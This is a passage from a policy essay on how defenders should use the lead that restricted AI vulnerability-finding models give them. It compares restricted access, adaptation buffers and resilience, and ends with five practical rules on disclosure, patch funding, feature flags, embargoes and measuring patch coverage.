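Publishing an exploit lets defenders test for one flaw, whereas a downloadable model gives them general help with finding flaws, writing patches and investigating attacks. Organisations with skilled staff but no place in a restricted programme gain the most. A hospital with nobody to install updates gains very little, while its attackers can make full use of the model.

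### One lead after another

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview and while most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired. Defenders may therefore always have a better model than attackers and still be working through an older model's findings. The newer model cannot protect a computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch for a flaw the older one found. Some people argue that the best model can always defend against weaker ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but doesn't think defenders should depend on it.

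mtslive's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* is more optimistic. It argues that Mythos Preview's results are what one would expect if each further flaw in a program were harder to find than the last. The model found several hundred flaws in Firefox, but only one old one in some of the most heavily tested software in the world. If that pattern is general, defenders who search first will leave little for attackers who get an equal model later.

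curl fits this argument, since Anthropic's models found only minor flaws in code that people had searched for years. radare2 does not fit it yet, because Anthropic's scanner found hundreds more problems after the maintainer had repaired everything found with OpenAI's help. The supply of flaws probably does run down in code that many people have searched, but far more slowly in the large body of code that few have. Developers also add new flaws as they write new code.

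The comparison holds only if something like a patch exists, as it does for most software flaws but not for every danger an AI model could create.

### Four positions on using the lead

Toner wrote about adaptation buffers in 2025 as an alternative to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious users permanently by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner accepts some limited measures to delay a capability's wide availability, which would lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts would also lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related argument. Controlling who has advanced models becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, so the paper urged more work on reducing the harm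 that a capability does once it has spread.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI models with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is physically hard to get. AI models need no ingredient that stays as scarce for as long.

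The events of 2026 support Toner's doubts about permanent restriction, since Anthropic's caution could not stop Z.ai. They are less encouraging about buffers, because in the first 143 days open-source maintainers repaired only a small part of what Anthropic reported to them. A supporter of permanent restriction could reply that if defenders can't prepare in time, dangerous models should stay scarce. But the restriction would have to bind developers in every country that can build such models, and because costs are falling, as Toner points out, there will be more of these developers each year.

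Ee and Kraprayoon want to do more with the time that restricted access provides. Their May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy introduced the term "differential access" for arranging access to AI to give defenders the greatest possible advantage over attackers. It proposed small coalitions of AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which joined Glasswing a year later. By June 2026 they thought such coalitions were not enough. They compare restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which saves lives only if people get vaccinated before it ends. China kept the virus out for two years, but many of its old people were still poorly protected when the restrictions ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

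Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for turning models into tools that a hospital or water company can use, and send engineers to set them up. One existing American programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment and software. The WannaCry attack supports their emphasis on people, because the NHS trusts had received two alerts about the patch and still hadn't installed it. However, Ee and Kraprayoon also want to test new tools in stages before trusting them where a mistake could hurt someone, and that could easily take longer than five months. Much of the work begun during one lead would therefore help defenders during a later one.

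Aspen Digital argues that the US government has focused on restricting models when the bottleneck is repair. It wants CISA to offer operators of critical infrastructure a catalogue of closed and open AI tools, with worked examples and training. It warns that without people who can check the results, such a programme "delivers noise without signal". It also doubts that restrictions keep much from attackers. Niels Provos, a security engineer, reproduced findings like those of Mythos Preview using models already on sale and a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task.

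Slow repair can also be an argument for restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws when almost none had a patch. But restriction doesn't solve the problem of slow repair if it shuts out people who would have made repairs, or if attackers can get equal results elsewhere. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that restriction does shut out such people. Provos's work is weaker evidence that attackers can get equal results elsewhere, since flaws are easier to find when somebody has already shown that they are there.

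Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, rely least on delay. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central. In computer security, that would include networks that contain a break-in and hospitals that can keep working while their records are offline.

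The patching record supports what Kapoor and colleagues say about organisations. A faster model would not have made the NHS trusts install the EternalBlue patch. Better-managed firewalls would have protected the trusts without it, but that kind of resilience depends on the same slow organisations. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about where the largest gains are, but a restricted model can find and fix flaws in the meantime, and defenders can accept their argument and still use one.

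### Five practical rules and what they cost

Distributors should hear of a flaw before the public does. Two months after Heartbleed, OpenSSL gave them three days' notice of another flaw, and they found two mistakes in the patch. But early notice also makes a leak more likely, as in the PHP case.

Early notice is also pointless when too many outsiders already know about the flaw. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel's developers now handle flaws found with AI in public, without an embargo. AI tools find the same flaws so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. Distributors therefore get no head start on these flaws. Private notice is most useful for flaws that only the best closed models can find, and only until an open-weight model can find them too.

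Maintainers may not know which distributors to tell. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of security flaws, reportedly built on Carnegie Mellon University's platform for coordinating disclosure. Aspen Digital found no explanation of how Gold Eagle would check patches or decide which were most urgent.

Funders should pay for repairs before they pay for more searching. Most of Anthropic's support for Glasswing paid for running the model, and between May and November the company sent open-source maintainers at least seven reports for every fix the maintainers released. It could have sent a fifth as many and still kept them fully occupied. The quick repairs to radare2 suggest that a project can do much more when somebody pays for the work.

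Searching less leaves some flaws unknown to defenders until an attacker with an open-weight model finds them, and a few may be worse than anything in the queue. A sensible compromise is to keep searching the most important software but at first send maintainers only the most dangerous findings. That needs better severity ratings than Claude's, which mark nearly everything as urgent.

Vendors should also prepare protections that need no patch. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *How to fix a bug in a fix* why patches are slow even in an emergency. A vendor can usually sort an urgent report and write a fix quickly, and partners that normally review updates, such as mobile networks, make exceptions. Testing and delivery are much harder to speed up. A bad update can leave a phone unable to work or to receive a correction, so vendors normally send updates to a few users first and watch for problems.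 Many devices check for updates only at set intervals, and some users put off installing them.

A feature flag, a switch inside a program that the vendor can set remotely, avoids much of this. The vendor tests the program with the switch on and off before shipping it, so in an emergency it can turn off the dangerous part with a tiny message and no untested code. Apple did this in 2019, switching off group FaceTime calls until it could fix a flaw that let callers eavesdrop on people who had not answered.

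Some vendors can also switch off an individual codec, the component that decodes sound or video, and use another for calls. Meta builds two versions of its video-calling library into the same app so that it can return users to the old version if the new one fails. Silvanovich suggests doing the same with two different libraries that do the same job. If attackers used a flaw in one, the vendor could switch to the other without any loss to users.

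CloudFlare used a simpler version of the idea against Heartbleed when it removed the heartbeat function, which its customers did not need. Usually the drawbacks are greater. Users may lose a function they rely on, and the vendor has to build and test switches for emergencies that may never come. A second library is also more code to maintain and may have its own flaws. And a flag cannot reach equipment that does not connect to its maker, such as many hospital scanners.

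Everyone involved in an embargo or an AI lead should plan for it to end early. The Spectre embargo ended six days before its date, and CERT/CC, which had received no notice, published mistaken advice. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six Linux flaws became public in October 2026 before their fixes were ready. One had a working exploit that gave full control of the machine, and developers had not yet merged a fix for it. Participants in an embargo should therefore have a warning and a mitigation ready to publish from the first weeks. Those using an AI lead should plan around the low end of the estimates of its length, about four months, and repair the most dangerous flaws first.

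Preparing for the window to close early wastes some work if it stays open, and can tempt defenders to accept hasty repairs. Intel's withdrawn microcode and the many failed patches in 1Password's experiment show that a quick fix can leave users no safer. An early mitigation followed by a well-tested patch will often be safer than one hurried patch.

The fifth rule is to publish patch coverage as well as the number of fixes. Anthropic's public count of fixes doesn't measure how many people the project has protected, and the Department of Health did not learn which NHS trusts were exposed until WannaCry spread. Deadlines will not provide this information. Under its new policy, Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed the flaws it reports, but it will publish on the same day either way.

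Measuring coverage costs money, and vendors may have to collect data that their users would prefer to keep private. Attackers can also use the figures to see which products are still worth attacking. Durumeric and colleagues avoided this after Heartbleed by publishing overall percentages and sending the addresses of vulnerable machines only to the people responsible for them.
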